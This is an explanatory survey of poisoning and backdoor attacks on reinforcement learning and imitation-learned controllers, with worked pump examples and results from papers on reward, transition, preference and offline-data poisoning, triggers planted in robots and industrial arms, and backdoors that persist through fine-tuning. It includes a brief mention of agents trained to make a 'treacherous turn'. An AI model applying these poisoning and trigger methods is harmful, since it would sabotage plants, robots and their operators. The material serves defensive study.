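*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) analyses attacks on transitions as well as rewards. Unlike reward attacks, transition attacks aren't always possible. If every state gives about the same reward, changing where actions appear to lead can't make one look better than another. When a transition attack is possible, the attacker can leave the target actions alone and make the alternatives appear to lead towards the worst state, as the repair does in the pump example.

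In a simulated chain of four states, reward attacks succeeded at every margin that Rakhsha and colleagues tried, while transition attacks became impossible above a margin of 0.85. Transition attacks also took longer to compute. On a chain of 100 states, the general transition attack took about 157 seconds, while the reward attack took less than one second. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, a later paper by Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze (2020), considers an attacker who can manipulate rewards and transitions together.

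False action labels are less effective than false rewards in the pump example. An attacker who can only swap the labels "normal" and "fast", and can't change the rewards, has to swap the labels on more than 1,000 of the 2,000 records to change the model's choice. With fewer swaps, most of the records labelled "normal" still come from runs at normal speed.

An attacker who sits between an online learner and the machine can also change the command itself. If the attacker stops the pump whenever the learner orders normal speed, normal speed will appear to earn no reward. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced this type of attack and showed that an attacker who doesn't know the environment can do nearly as well as one who does. The proofs cover only tasks with short, repeated episodes and sets of states and actions small enough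 to list in a table.

A false state makes the learner apply a true result to the wrong conditions. Suppose running a bearing fast is harmless when it is cool but ruins it when it is hot. If someone changes the temperature from 60 °C to 90 °C in the records of cool, fast runs, the learner learns that fast running is safe for a hot bearing, even though the recorded actions and rewards are all correct.

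### How errors grow

A small error in the reward becomes a large error in long-run value because the learner counts it again at every future step. A constant error *d* adds up to

$$d + \gamma d + \gamma^2 d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount of 0.99, this is 100 times the original error, so a rise of 0.21 in the mean reward for fast speed lifted its apparent return from 80 to 101. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) proved in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that the error can't exceed this multiple in Q-learning, a common method that keeps a table of action values and updates one entry after each step. If the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, no sequence of changes can hold a value more than Δ/(1 − *γ*) away from the truth in the long run.

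A large error in value doesn't always change behaviour. If a faulty power meter adds 0.10 to the reward at both speeds, every long-run value rises by 10 and normal speed is still the better choice. Poisoning changes the policy only if it favours some actions or states over others.

Errors can also grow, or at least persist, because an online learner's policy determines what data it collects next. Suppose the pump's learner starts from the poisoned archive, then runs the pump, receives true rewards and averages them with the old records. It estimates that fast speed earns 1.01, so it runs at fast speed and records 0.80 each time. After 51 steps the average falls below 1.00 and the learner returns to normal speed without intervention.

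If the attacker had instead lowered 50 normal-speed rewards by 4.2, the mean for normal speed would be 0.79. The learner would again prefer fast speed, but this time the wrong estimate would be the one for normal speed, which it no longer uses. It would need 51 true normal-speed records to correct the mistake. Collecting them would take about 1,000 steps if it tried normal speed at random on 5% of steps, and it would never recover if it never experimented. An attacker who makes a good action look bad therefore does more lasting harm than one who makes a bad action look good. The difference could be large in a plant, where operators have good reason to limit random experiments.

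### Attacks during online learning

An attacker can alter an archive once, but must keep attacking an online learner while it gathers data. Rakhsha and colleagues' online attack leaves the reward for the target action unchanged and lowers the rewards for the others, so the attacker has less to change as the learner settles on the target action. In their simulations, both the share of non-target actions and the average amount of change per step fell over time. When the attacker also altered the rewards for target actions, the changes kept accumulating.

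Zhang and colleagues asked how much an attacker gains by watching the learner. A non-adaptive attack makes the same change whenever the same action leads from one state to another. An adaptive attack also depends on the learner's current table of values. This lets the attacker lure the learner into a rarely visited state, set its action there, and move on to the next state.

One experiment compared adaptive attacks, which watch the learner, with non-adaptive attacks, which don't, on a chain of five states where the attacker wanted the learner to walk into a wall. In 100,000 steps, a non-adaptive attack that could change each reward by up to 0.2 left the learner off target for about 9,430 steps. An adaptive attack with a limit of 1 left it off target for about 30 steps. These figures exaggerate the benefit of watching, because the adaptive attacker could also make larger changes. When both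 had a limit of 2, the number of off-target steps grew exponentially with the length of the chain for the best non-adaptive attack found, but only linearly for the adaptive attacks. With a limit of 0.1, watching the learner gave no advantage.

An attacker would need access to the training computer to read a learner's internal values at every step, and with that access might simply replace the policy. Attacks that need less knowledge are more relevant to a plant. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack on a series of learners whose algorithms and environment the attacker doesn't know at the start, and proves that it does nearly as well as the best attack with full knowledge. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) corrupted rewards in a small fraction of the training steps, without knowledge of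 the algorithm or the dynamics, and several widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms learned poor policies for simulated control tasks. They aimed to make the learned policies perform badly, which is easier than making a learner adopt a specific policy.

### When reward poisoning fails

Ma and colleagues' guarantee that an attacker can teach any policy assumes no limit on the size of false rewards. For Q-learning with a limit on how much each reward can be changed, Zhang and colleagues derived two thresholds. If the limit is below the lower threshold, the learner always finds the best policy eventually, and if it is above the higher one, a non-adaptive attack can always succeed. For the pump, their formulas give thresholds of 0.001 and 0.199. The theory doesn't settle what happens between them, although the last attack in the pump table works with changes of just over 0.10.

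Both limits rise with the gap in value between the best action and the other actions, so Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gap, but it wouldn't help against someone who falsifies the sensor readings used to calculate the rewards, because the resulting error would also grow tenfold.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found that the effect of an attack depends on whether rewards have a fixed range. Without one, an attacker who changes only rewards can impose any policy on any learner that learns at close to the best possible rate. The total tampering required is of order √*T* over *T* rounds of training, so a training run 100 times as long would require only about ten times as much. When rewards have a fixed range, reward poisoning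 alone can fail, as it does in a small task the researchers constructed. An attacker who can also change the learner's actions can again succeed with tampering of order √*T*, without any knowledge of the environment. A plant that clips its rewards should therefore also protect the path that carries commands to the machine.

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, gave an exact test for a broader class of problems, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a set of features. The test searches for a set of false rewards that

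- makes the target action better than every other action, by some margin, in each state that the target policy visits,
- leaves the rewards for the target actions themselves unchanged, and
- respects a limit on the size of the reward function.

If the best achievable margin is positive, an attacker who knows the environment can impose the policy with total tampering that grows more slowly than the length of training. If the margin is zero or negative, the tampering must grow in proportion to the length of training for the attack to succeed, even against a standard learner with no special protection.

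The pump example shows how a problem can resist attack. Suppose the pump has three speeds, slow, normal and fast, and the learner assumes that reward is a straight-line function of speed. A straight line is always highest at one end unless it is flat, so no false rewards can make the learner strictly prefer normal speed. A learner that kept a separate average for each speed would not have this protection. But the straight-line assumption also prevents the learner from preferring normal speed when it really is the best, so resistance to poisoning can come with a worse model.

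Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a car that has to climb a hill, and a pendulum. None of these is truly linear, so they first trained a model to find features in which each task is approximately linear. Each training run produced different features, and the test could classify the same task as vulnerable in one run and resistant in another. They collected 100 vulnerable and 100 resistant cases per task and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes. The agent learned the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of the cases classified as vulnerable, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of those classified as resistant.

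The test is a good predictor but not a guarantee, since about one in ten of the cases it predicted would resist the attack did not. The theorem covers the linear approximation rather than the original task, as the paper points out. It also concerns an attacker who wants the controller to learn a particular policy. A saboteur who only wants the controller to perform badly can choose from many policies, and resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to the others.

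### Poisoning recorded data in practice

The theory mostly concerns small problems or learners that keep gathering data, whereas most industrial uses would probably start from an archive of existing data. Two papers from 2025 tested attacks on offline reinforcement learning with deep networks, and in both, the attacker did the most damage by targeting unusual records.

*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the coverage of the data, or how well the records represent the situations the learned policy will meet. Gaps in coverage compound over a sequence of steps. If a policy chooses each of five successive actions twice as often as it occurs in the data, the whole sequence is 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 times as common in use as in training. The paper proves that the upper bound on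 the learner's error can grow exponentially in this way, though the actual error may be smaller.

One attack removes rare behaviour from the recorded data in four steps. It sorts the recorded pairs of states and actions into a few groups (eight in one task), describes each short sequence by the groups it passes through, finds the rarest sequences, and alters their states and actions slightly until they fall into common groups. In a plant, the rare sequences might be cold starts, emergency stops and recoveries from a blocked valve, which an operator would least want missing from a controller's training data.

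The experiments used three simulated robots (Walker2D, Hopper and Half-Cheetah) and a driving simulator, Carla. The attacker poisoned 1% of the data and kept each change below 5% of the largest value in the record. Across four learning algorithms, the average return fell by 83% when the attacker grouped the records by raw values, and by 90% when the attacker used the encoder of a policy trained on clean data. Driving was the hardest task to poison, with losses of 68% and 85%. One of the four algorithms imitates the recorded actions and ignores rewards, so clipping rewards would not have protected it, and it did as badly as the others.

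On Walker2D, an attacker with access to only 1% of the archived data still reduced the return of one algorithm, CQL, by 70%. Altering the rare sequences did more harm than deleting them. An anomaly detector called GradCon performed about as poorly on the poisoned data as on clean data, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed detections and false alarms) of about 12% on each. This result covers only one detector, which doesn't use any knowledge of how the robots move.

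The 5% limit still allows large relative changes to some sensor data. It is based on the largest value in a record, so if a record contains a pressure of 100 bar and a vibration of 0.5 mm/s, the attacker could change the vibration by up to 5 mm/s, ten times its true value. Engineers usually rescale their channels before training, which would prevent most of these large changes.

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked at how an attacker should divide a fixed budget of changes among the records. Their answer uses the temporal-difference error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation for a single record:

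$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_i,a') - Q(s_i,a_i)$$

A large gap |*δ<sub>i</sub>*| means that the outcome was far from what the learner predicted, and records with large gaps have the most influence on what it learns next. Suppose an attacker wants to maximize the sum of |*δ<sub>i</sub>*| times the size of each change, while keeping the sum of the squared changes within a fixed limit. The best solution makes each change proportional to |*δ<sub>i</sub>*|. This derivation assumes that influence depends only on the gap, which is a simplification for deep networks.

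On Walker2D, CQL scored 3,718 with clean data. Random noise on random records reduced the score to 3,152, and changes in a harmful direction on random records reduced it to 2,129. Equal-sized changes to the most surprising records reduced it to 929, and the proportional attack reduced it to 681. Choosing the right records therefore mattered much more than how the budget was divided among them. In another setting, the equal-sized changes did more damage than the proportional ones.

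Qiu and colleagues describe each budget by a pair of numbers, presumably the share of records changed and the size of the changes, whose product is always about 0.005. CQL's loss was 82% at (0.01, 0.5) and 28% at (0.1, 0.05). If that reading of the pairs is right, a few large changes do far more harm than many small ones. An algorithm called IQL had the smallest losses, between 14% and 33%. Qiu and colleagues also claim that the attack evades detection, but they report no detection results, and their scores cover only Walker2D.

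The table compares the two attacks using the algorithms and task they have in common. For the first attack, it shows the version that targets raw data, and for the second, the most damaging budget. The clean scores differ, so only the percentages are roughly comparable.

| Algorithm | Zhou and colleagues: clean → poisoned | Qiu and colleagues: clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,132 → 438 (−86%) | 3,718 → 681 (−82%) |
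| BCQ | 2,341 → 365 (−84%) | 2,984 → 522 (−83%) |
| BEAR | 2,593 → 221 (−91%) | 2,763 → 411 (−85%) |

All three algorithms have safeguards that discourage actions the data doesn't support. These safeguards depend on the records being true, so they offer little protection when the records are misleading.

The same percentages can't be assumed to hold for a plant. Walker2D simulates a two-legged robot, and a fall ends the run, so one bad action can eliminate most of the return. A slow process with a large tank or furnace gives a controller, or an operator, more time to recover. However, a policy that wastes 5% of a plant's energy is much harder to notice than a robot falling over.

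### Poisoned preferences

Some rewards come from people instead of sensors. Engineers may show operators two recorded runs, ask which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the answers. The difference in reward between the runs is usually set to the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If operators prefer normal speed in 70 of 100 comparisons, normal speed gets a reward ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 higher than fast speed. If someone reverses 21 of those 70 answers, normal speed has 49 and fast speed has 51, so the policy learns to run fast. The sensor readings are all still correct, and a reversed answer looks like an honest difference of opinion. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical hostile user who reacts angrily to a chatbot's friendly remarks so that it learns to avoid them. They also cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which a group of Twitter users taught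 to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release in 2016.

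## How are hidden triggers planted in controllers and robots?

A backdoor changes a policy's behaviour only when a trigger is present. An attacker plants one by altering a small number of training records to pair the trigger with the wrong action and a good reward. A backdoor is harder to notice than reward poisoning without a trigger, which affects the policy all the time, so an operator may eventually see wasted energy or worn bearings.

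The pump with two speeds shows why this takes so few records. Normal speed earns 1.00 per step, fast speed earns 0.80, and the archive holds 1,000 records of each. An attacker picks ten records of each speed, adds a brief ripple to the vibration reading in all twenty, and swaps the two rewards. A simple learner that keeps a separate average for each state would compute these values:

| Vibration reading | Mean reward at normal speed | Mean reward at fast speed | Learner's choice |
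|---|---|---|---|
| No ripple | 1.00 (990 records) | 0.80 (990 records) | Normal |
| Ripple | 0.80 (10 records) | 1.00 (10 records) | Fast |

The poisoning rate is 1%. Without the ripple, the averages are unchanged, so the pump runs as well as it did on clean data. Clipping the rewards doesn't help, because both reward values already occur in the archive. The trigger-free attack that stayed within the clipping range needed 201 false records to outweigh the genuine ones. Here no genuine record contains the ripple, so two false records would be enough for this learner. A neural network would need more, because it also applies what it learned from records without the ripple to records with it.

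### Performance without the trigger and success with it

A backdoor study needs to measure both clean performance, which is how well the policy does its job when the trigger is absent, and attack success. Attack success is usually the share of triggered trials in which the system does what the attacker wanted, though some studies report the policy's reward when the trigger is present.

Vyas (2025), in *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, writes the attacker's aims as three conditions:

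$$|R(\pi^*,E)-R(\pi_b,E)|<\varepsilon_1$$
$$R(\pi^*,E)-R(\pi_b,\tilde{E}) \;\text{ as large as possible}$$
$$|R(\pi^*,E)-R(\pi^*,\tilde{E})|<\varepsilon_2$$

*R* is the expected total reward, *π*\* a clean policy, *π<sub>b</sub>* the backdoored one, *E* the normal environment and *Ẽ* the same environment with the trigger in it. The backdoored policy must match the clean one when the trigger is absent and do far worse when it is present. The trigger must barely affect the clean policy.

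A false sensor reading, such as a wrong pressure value, can cause errors in any controller, poisoned or not. Researchers therefore can't tell how much of the damage comes from the backdoor unless they also test the trigger on a policy trained without poisoned data.

### From video games to recorded data

The early experiments used Atari video games. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.025% of the training data, and kept the false rewards within the normal range. The agents played about as well as clean ones until the trigger appeared, and then their performance collapsed. Defences built for classifiers did not work on these agents.

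Vyas describes the two kinds of attacker in that study. The strong attacker runs the training, as a cloud provider might, and can change states, actions and rewards at every step. The weak attacker can only tamper with the environment, so it can falsify states and rewards but not actions.

TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, built its own reinforcement learning examples with simpler triggers that were not images. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports early successes, but mixed results when the team moved on to harder cases, in which several agents learned together or an agent switched from good behaviour to bad (a "treacherous turn").

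Later attacks needed less control over training or used it more sparingly. *BAFFLE* (2022) targets offline reinforcement learning, where the attacker only has to alter a stored dataset. To find the worst action in each state, the attacker first trains an agent to earn as little reward as possible. The attacker then adds records to the dataset that combine this action with the trigger and a high reward, and agents that train on it acquire the backdoor.

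*SleeperNets* (2024) targets online learning. The attacker waits until a training episode ends, then chooses which states and rewards to alter before the policy learns from them. Seeing the whole episode helps the attacker choose well, but Vyas notes that this requires full access to the training machine.

Vyas also tested which triggers a published defence could remove in the game Breakout. The defence records which image patterns occur in clean play and strips everything else from the screen before the policy receives it. With about 21,000 clean samples, it removed a white square in the corner of the screen. It failed to remove a trigger that looked like a missing brick, because bricks go missing in every game. In an industrial plant, the equivalent would be a trigger made of sensor readings that are each normal.

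### Triggers made of normal sensor values

Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, designed such a trigger for offline reinforcement learning. The attacker may alter at most 5% of the records and has no access to the training itself. The attack has four steps:

1. Train a model on the clean data and select the records with the largest temporal-difference error, the measure of surprise that also guided the trigger-free attacks on recorded data.
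2. Find a sensor channel that closely follows other channels. In the selected records, set it to its 95th percentile, a high but valid value, and leave the other channels alone.
3. Replace the recorded action with a worse one nearby, by moving in small steps towards a lower estimated value.
4. Attach a high reward. The paper's text specifies the maximum reward, while its algorithm uses the 75th percentile of the recorded rewards.

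On a pump, the trigger might be a high flow reading combined with a low motor current. Both values would pass a range check, but a check that compared the two could catch the mismatch. The small steps keep the false action close to the recorded ones, so the safeguards in algorithms such as CQL are less likely to reject it.

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on three simulated robots. The table shows the reward that CQL earned after training on the poisoned data.

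| Task | No trigger | Trigger every 10 steps | Every 20 steps | Every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3,430 | 452 | 3,166 | 3,176 |
| Hopper | 1,941 | 33 | 1,377 | 1,930 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,726 | 2,873 | 3,669 | 4,266 |

The effect fades quickly as the trigger becomes rarer. On Walker2D, a trigger on every tenth step cut the reward by 87%, but one on every twentieth step cut it by only 8%. The robot apparently recovers from an occasional bad action.

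The comparison with *BAFFLE* shows why clean performance matters. With 10% of the data poisoned, *BAFFLE* reduced Hopper's triggered reward to 29, slightly lower than the 33 in the table. But Hopper's reward without the trigger was only 951, compared with about 2,000 for a healthy policy, so an owner would probably have rejected the poisoned policy in testing. Zhao and colleagues had the same problem when they doubled their own poisoning rate to 10%, which cut Hopper's clean reward to 937.

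They don't report how a clean policy performs with the false readings. In another experiment, they poisoned random records instead of surprising ones, and the trigger reduced the Walker2D reward only from 3,485 to 2,972, so the false readings alone can't explain the drop to 452. On Half-Cheetah, even with random poisoning, the trigger reduced the reward from 4,796 to 3,310. Much of the loss there may come from the false readings themselves, which would hurt an unpoisoned controller too.

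A 5% budget can also mean a large number of records. A plant that stores one record a minute has 525,600 after a year, and 5% of those is more than 26,000.

### A patch on the floor

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, tested a backdoor on a physical TurtleBot3 Burger, a small wheeled research robot with a top speed of 0.22 metres per second in this setup. The robot had to drive to a goal around obstacles. Its policy uses a camera image and 36 laser distance readings to set the forward speed and turning rate. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, which covered about 4% of the image in training. The attacker wanted the robot to turn left, turn right, drive straight ahead or stop when it saw the patch.

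Huang and colleagues treat the laser readings as the main obstacle for the attacker. The patch changes the camera image, but the attacker can't control the laser's distance readings, which vary with the robot's position. A policy that has learned to react to the patch with one set of readings may ignore it when the readings are different.

The researchers solved this by varying the patch during training. They used an image generator to produce many versions, randomly changed each version's size and brightness, and sometimes covered part of it. They inserted the patches at the 5% of training steps where the outcome differed most from the policy's estimate, because those steps influence learning most. The table gives the results on the real robot when trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

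| Version of the attack | Success without the patch | Attack success with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack, 5% of steps | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| One fixed patch | 86.0% | 43.4% |
| No random changes to the patch | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| Random choice of steps | 90.2% | 51.6% |
| Full attack, 10% of steps | 87.3% | 88.7% |
| Full attack, 15% of steps | 81.6% | 89.4% |

The attack succeeded about half as often with a single fixed patch. Most attacks developed in simulators use fixed triggers, so the difference suggests that they would lose much of their effect on real machines. A process controller may read dozens of instruments, so an attacker who can falsify only one of them would probably have even less success.

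Huang and colleagues don't state how many trials they ran, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for these percentages. Their method also doesn't match the attacker they describe, who can only insert altered samples into the training data. The method retrains a clean policy with an extra objective that rewards the attacker's chosen movement, which requires control of the training run. The experiment is therefore closer to a supplier delivering a tampered policy than to an intruder editing stored training data.

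The robot's speed limits, collision avoidance and emergency braking stayed on during the trials, which makes the test more realistic than the simulated ones. However, a robot can stop or turn into open space without violating any of these safeguards, so a high success rate doesn't mean the attack could defeat them.

### Common objects beside an industrial arm

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, a workshop paper by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (September 2026), reports the test closest to factory conditions. The test used two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. The two tasks were sorting grey and black screws into separate containers and placing parts on a tray by colour.

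These arms learned by imitation rather than reinforcement. A person steered each arm through the task by remote control, and the policy learned to reproduce the recorded movements from camera images. This kind of training has no reward to falsify, so the attacker changes the recorded movements instead. Zhang and colleagues placed an object in the background of a demonstration and altered only one segment, making the gripper drop the part while lifting it.

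They modified five episodes, a poisoning rate of 0.1, which implies about 50 demonstrations in total. The triggers were objects that would look normal in an industrial workspace. Each figure in the table comes from ten runs of the poisoned policy.

| Arm and task | Task completed without the trigger | Attack succeeded with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC, sorting screws | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC, boxing parts | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
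| xArm, sorting screws | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm, boxing parts | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The arms completed the task in 37 of 40 runs without the trigger, and the attack worked in 36 of 40 runs with it. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate, since 9 successes out of 10 are compatible with anything from about 55% to almost 100%. They do show that the backdoor works more often than chance could explain. Zhang and colleagues report no runs of a clean policy with the trigger objects present. A strange object on the table might disrupt any such policy, but it seems unlikely to make the arm drop the part during the lift, as the attacker planned.

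The researchers tried two remedies on the sorting task, with five runs each. Further training on clean demonstrations barely helped, as the attack still worked in three or four of the five runs and the arm never completed the task. The other remedy was to find suspicious areas in the background of each camera image and paint over them before the policy received it. The arm then completed the task in all five runs. The paper also reports one successful attack, which is hard to reconcile with that result if both counts come from the same runs. An attacker could avoid this remedy by putting the trigger on the workpiece or the arm.

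The paper concludes that the triggers bypass conventional safety filters, but it describes no test against such a filter. The claim is still plausible, because these filters check joint positions, speeds and forces, and an arm that opens its gripper too early stays within the limits for all three.

### A trigger in the robot's own position

Someone has to place a physical trigger such as a patch or a misplaced tool. In *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026) simulated a backdoor triggered by the robot's position, so nobody has to be on site. The robot takes inventory in a shop and regularly drives to a charging station. The backdoor activates when the robot enters a 20 by 20 centimetre square around the station.

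The controller learned to imitate a conventional controller from about 100,000 recorded steps. The backdoor is a second, smaller network that the attacker adds to the robot's software after training. As Younesi and colleagues point out, this is not data poisoning. The added network multiplies both wheel speeds by a factor, which is 1 during normal driving. In one simulated scenario, the factor fell to nearly 0 inside the square, and the robot stopped about 9 centimetres short of the charger. In the other, the factor jumped to 10, and the robot suddenly accelerated.

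Staff would probably take the stopped robot for an ordinary malfunction. The acceleration attack was less well hidden. Outside the square, the factor should have been exactly 1, but by the paper's measure it was off by about 0.3 on average, perhaps mostly near the edge. The paper also describes no limit on wheel speed in the simulation, and a real motor controller would probably reject a command ten times the normal one.

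The experiment shows how specific a trigger in the process state can be. On a compressor, the equivalent might be a particular load during a restart, which could occur once a year and never during acceptance tests. The experiment included no physical trials and does not establish how much poisoned data would produce the same behaviour.

### What the attacker has to reach

The attacks differ most in the access they need, both during training and afterwards.

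| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access before use | Trigger in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiourti and colleagues | States, rewards and, for the strong attacker, actions | Training process or environment | Pattern in the game image |
| *BAFFLE* | Adds false records | Stored dataset | Altered state |
| *SleeperNets* | States and rewards of finished episodes | Training machine | Altered state |
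| Zhao and colleagues | States, actions and rewards in up to 5% of records | Entire stored dataset | False reading on one channel |
| Huang and colleagues | Camera images and the training objective | Training process | Patch on the floor |
| Zhang and colleagues | Parts of five demonstrations | Demonstration files | Object near the task |
| Younesi and colleagues | Adds a second network | Robot's software | Robot's own position |

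Attacks that need access to the training process are still possible when a company trains its models in-house. Vyas planted backdoors in game-playing agents by corrupting only the component that temporarily stores the agent's experience during training. Developers usually take this component from a public software library and seldom inspect it.

The attack on the industrial arm needed the least access. A contractor who records demonstrations could alter five files, and anyone who walks past the bench could place the trigger object there. It is unknown whether five files would be enough among 5,000 demonstrations. If the share of poisoned files matters more than their number, the attacker would need to alter 500.

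For a controller that relies on process sensors, the trigger may be harder to deliver than the poison. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the attacker had to falsify a reading while the robot was running, either at regular intervals or in a short burst. On Walker2D, a single burst of five steps cut CQL's reward by 42%. An attacker with that access could also mislead an unpoisoned controller directly, by false data injection. The backdoor might still be useful if it turned a small, inconspicuous change in one reading into a large wrong action. A trigger that arises from the process itself would not require falsified readings, but neither set of physical trials covered here tested one. Both used cameras, and neither involved a pump, a furnace or any other continuous process.

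Most of the experiments also lacked the independent protection that a plant would have. A pressure switch that trips a compressor at 12 bar works whatever the policy outputs, and a relief valve doesn't depend on software. Such devices would block many of the most violent actions that a backdoor could cause, but they would not react to a dropped part, a screw in the wrong container or a robot that stops just short of its charger.

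## Does poison survive transfer to a new task or plant?

A company that adapts a pre-trained model to its own machines can be exposed to poisoning at two stages. In upstream poisoning, the encoder arrives with a backdoor or a false correlation because someone tampered with the supplier's data or the model file. In downstream poisoning, the encoder is clean and the attacker corrupts the company's own fine-tuning data. Both can occur together, for example if a supplier plants the same trigger in the encoder and in sample data it provides, or if two attackers independently poison the encoder and the fine-tuning data.

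Downstream poisoning resembles an attack on any other small training set. Upstream poisoning must also survive the company's further training on clean data, which might remove it.

### Why clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor intact

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain the problem with a linear classifier. For one training record, the gradient of the loss is

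$$\nabla_w \ell = \left(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i\right) x_i$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the record's inputs, *y<sub>i</sub>* its label (0 or 1), *w* the weights and *σ*(*w*<sup>⊤</sup>*x<sub>i</sub>*) the predicted probability. Each training step moves the weights by a multiple of this gradient. If an input is zero in every new record, its part of the gradient is always zero and its weight never changes.

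Suppose a fault detector has two inputs, the vibration level and the strength of a certain ripple in the signal. The supplier's poisoned data has given the ripple a weight of −6. Fine-tuning on the customer's records sets the vibration weight to 3 and the constant term to −4, but leaves the ripple's weight at −6 because those records contain no ripple. A worn bearing with a vibration level of 2 scores 3 × 2 − 4 = 2, which corresponds to an 88% chance of a fault. Adding a ripple of strength 1 lowers the score to −4 and the chance to 2%.

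The inputs don't have to be exactly zero. If the customer has 500 recordings of 2,000 readings each, every update is a combination of those 500 recordings, so fine-tuning can't change the model in at least 1,500 independent directions. A trigger that lies in one of those directions keeps its full effect. Many training programs shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would slowly erode the backdoor. At 0.01% per step, the ripple's weight would keep about 90% of its strength after 1,000 steps.

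In a deep network, many features share the same weights, so training on clean data can weaken a backdoor by accident. How often this happens depends on how much of the network the customer trains. Full fine-tuning updates every layer. Freezing the encoder and training only the head, the last layer or last few layers, needs less memory, but Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) point out its weakness in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*. If the trigger makes the frozen layers produce the features of, say, a healthy bearing, the head receives exactly what it would receive from a healthy bearing, and no amount of training can teach it to tell the two apart.

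Salman and colleagues compared training only the last layer with full fine-tuning on image tasks. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without changing any labels, and trained a network on the dataset. They then adapted the network to other image tasks with clean data and measured how often the square turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The planted correlation carried over to all the tasks when they trained only the last layer. It carried over less with full fine-tuning, and the effect was weaker in the other network designs they tested than in the one used for the main experiments.

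The share of dog pictures with the square affected the original network but had no clear effect on the adapted ones. A customer therefore can't assume that a weak correlation in the original training data will do little harm.

Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the correlation by adding the square at random to all classes in the new data. This worked with full fine-tuning but only partly with a frozen encoder. The customer would have to know the trigger to do this deliberately, but it could sometimes happen by luck. If the customer's pumps have drives that produce the same ripple, the fine-tuning data would include it for both healthy and faulty machines.

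### Biases that nobody planted

The same mechanism preserves ordinary biases in a supplier's data. In one experiment, Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which people appeared only with dogs. They then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of each animal with no people in them. The adapted network was still highly sensitive to people, whether they had fine-tuned only the last layer or every layer, because nothing in the new pictures contradicted the link between people and dogs.

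Another network learned to classify faces as old or young from 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of old and young women, and no men, it still tended to classify men as old. Adding equal numbers of old and young men to the fine-tuning data did not remove the bias when the encoder was frozen.

In both cases the researchers had exaggerated a bias on purpose, but they also found biases in the standard ImageNet data. A network trained on ImageNet associates a round yellow shape with tennis balls and a chain-like pattern with fences. After the network was fine-tuned on a ten-class task that includes neither object, its predictions still shifted when the researchers overlaid these patterns on the test images. The predictions of a network trained from scratch on the same task did not shift.

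A compressor manufacturer could pass on a similar bias without an attacker. If it tests machines at full load to make them fail sooner, the encoder may associate full load with failure. A customer whose compressors run at 60% load would fine-tune and test the detector without noticing the bias, then get false alarms in the first week of full production.

### Billboards beside the traffic lights

Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, tested downstream poisoning in a driving simulator. A network learned to recognise red, yellow and green traffic lights in one town with 24 lights, where it was 99.57% accurate. In a second town with 37 lights, its accuracy was only 65.51%. This drop gives an engineer good reason to retrain, and retraining on clean data from the second town raised accuracy to 98.25%, even on test images that included billboards.

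During retraining, the attacker in the experiment uses electronic billboards beside some of the lights to show a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. The attacker never touches the data, and an honest person labels every image correctly, but the network still learns to use the animals as evidence because they are an easy cue. Once the car is in use, the attacker changes the pairing to show a cat with a green light, a fish with a red one and a dog with a yellow one.

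| Lights with billboards during retraining | Accuracy with billboards at the same lights | Accuracy with billboards at other lights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 37 | 77% | 85% |
| 5 of 37 | 69% | 75% |
| 9 of 37 | 64% | 73% |
| 18 of 37 | 62% | 63% |
| 37 of 37 | 34% | – |

Three billboards cut accuracy by 21 percentage points at those lights, and the false cue also worked at intersections that had no billboard during retraining. Moving the billboards by a few metres made little difference. Even with a billboard at every light, the network still relied partly on the lights themselves, because some of its answers were right. Each animal now accompanied a different colour, so relying only on the animals would have made every answer wrong.

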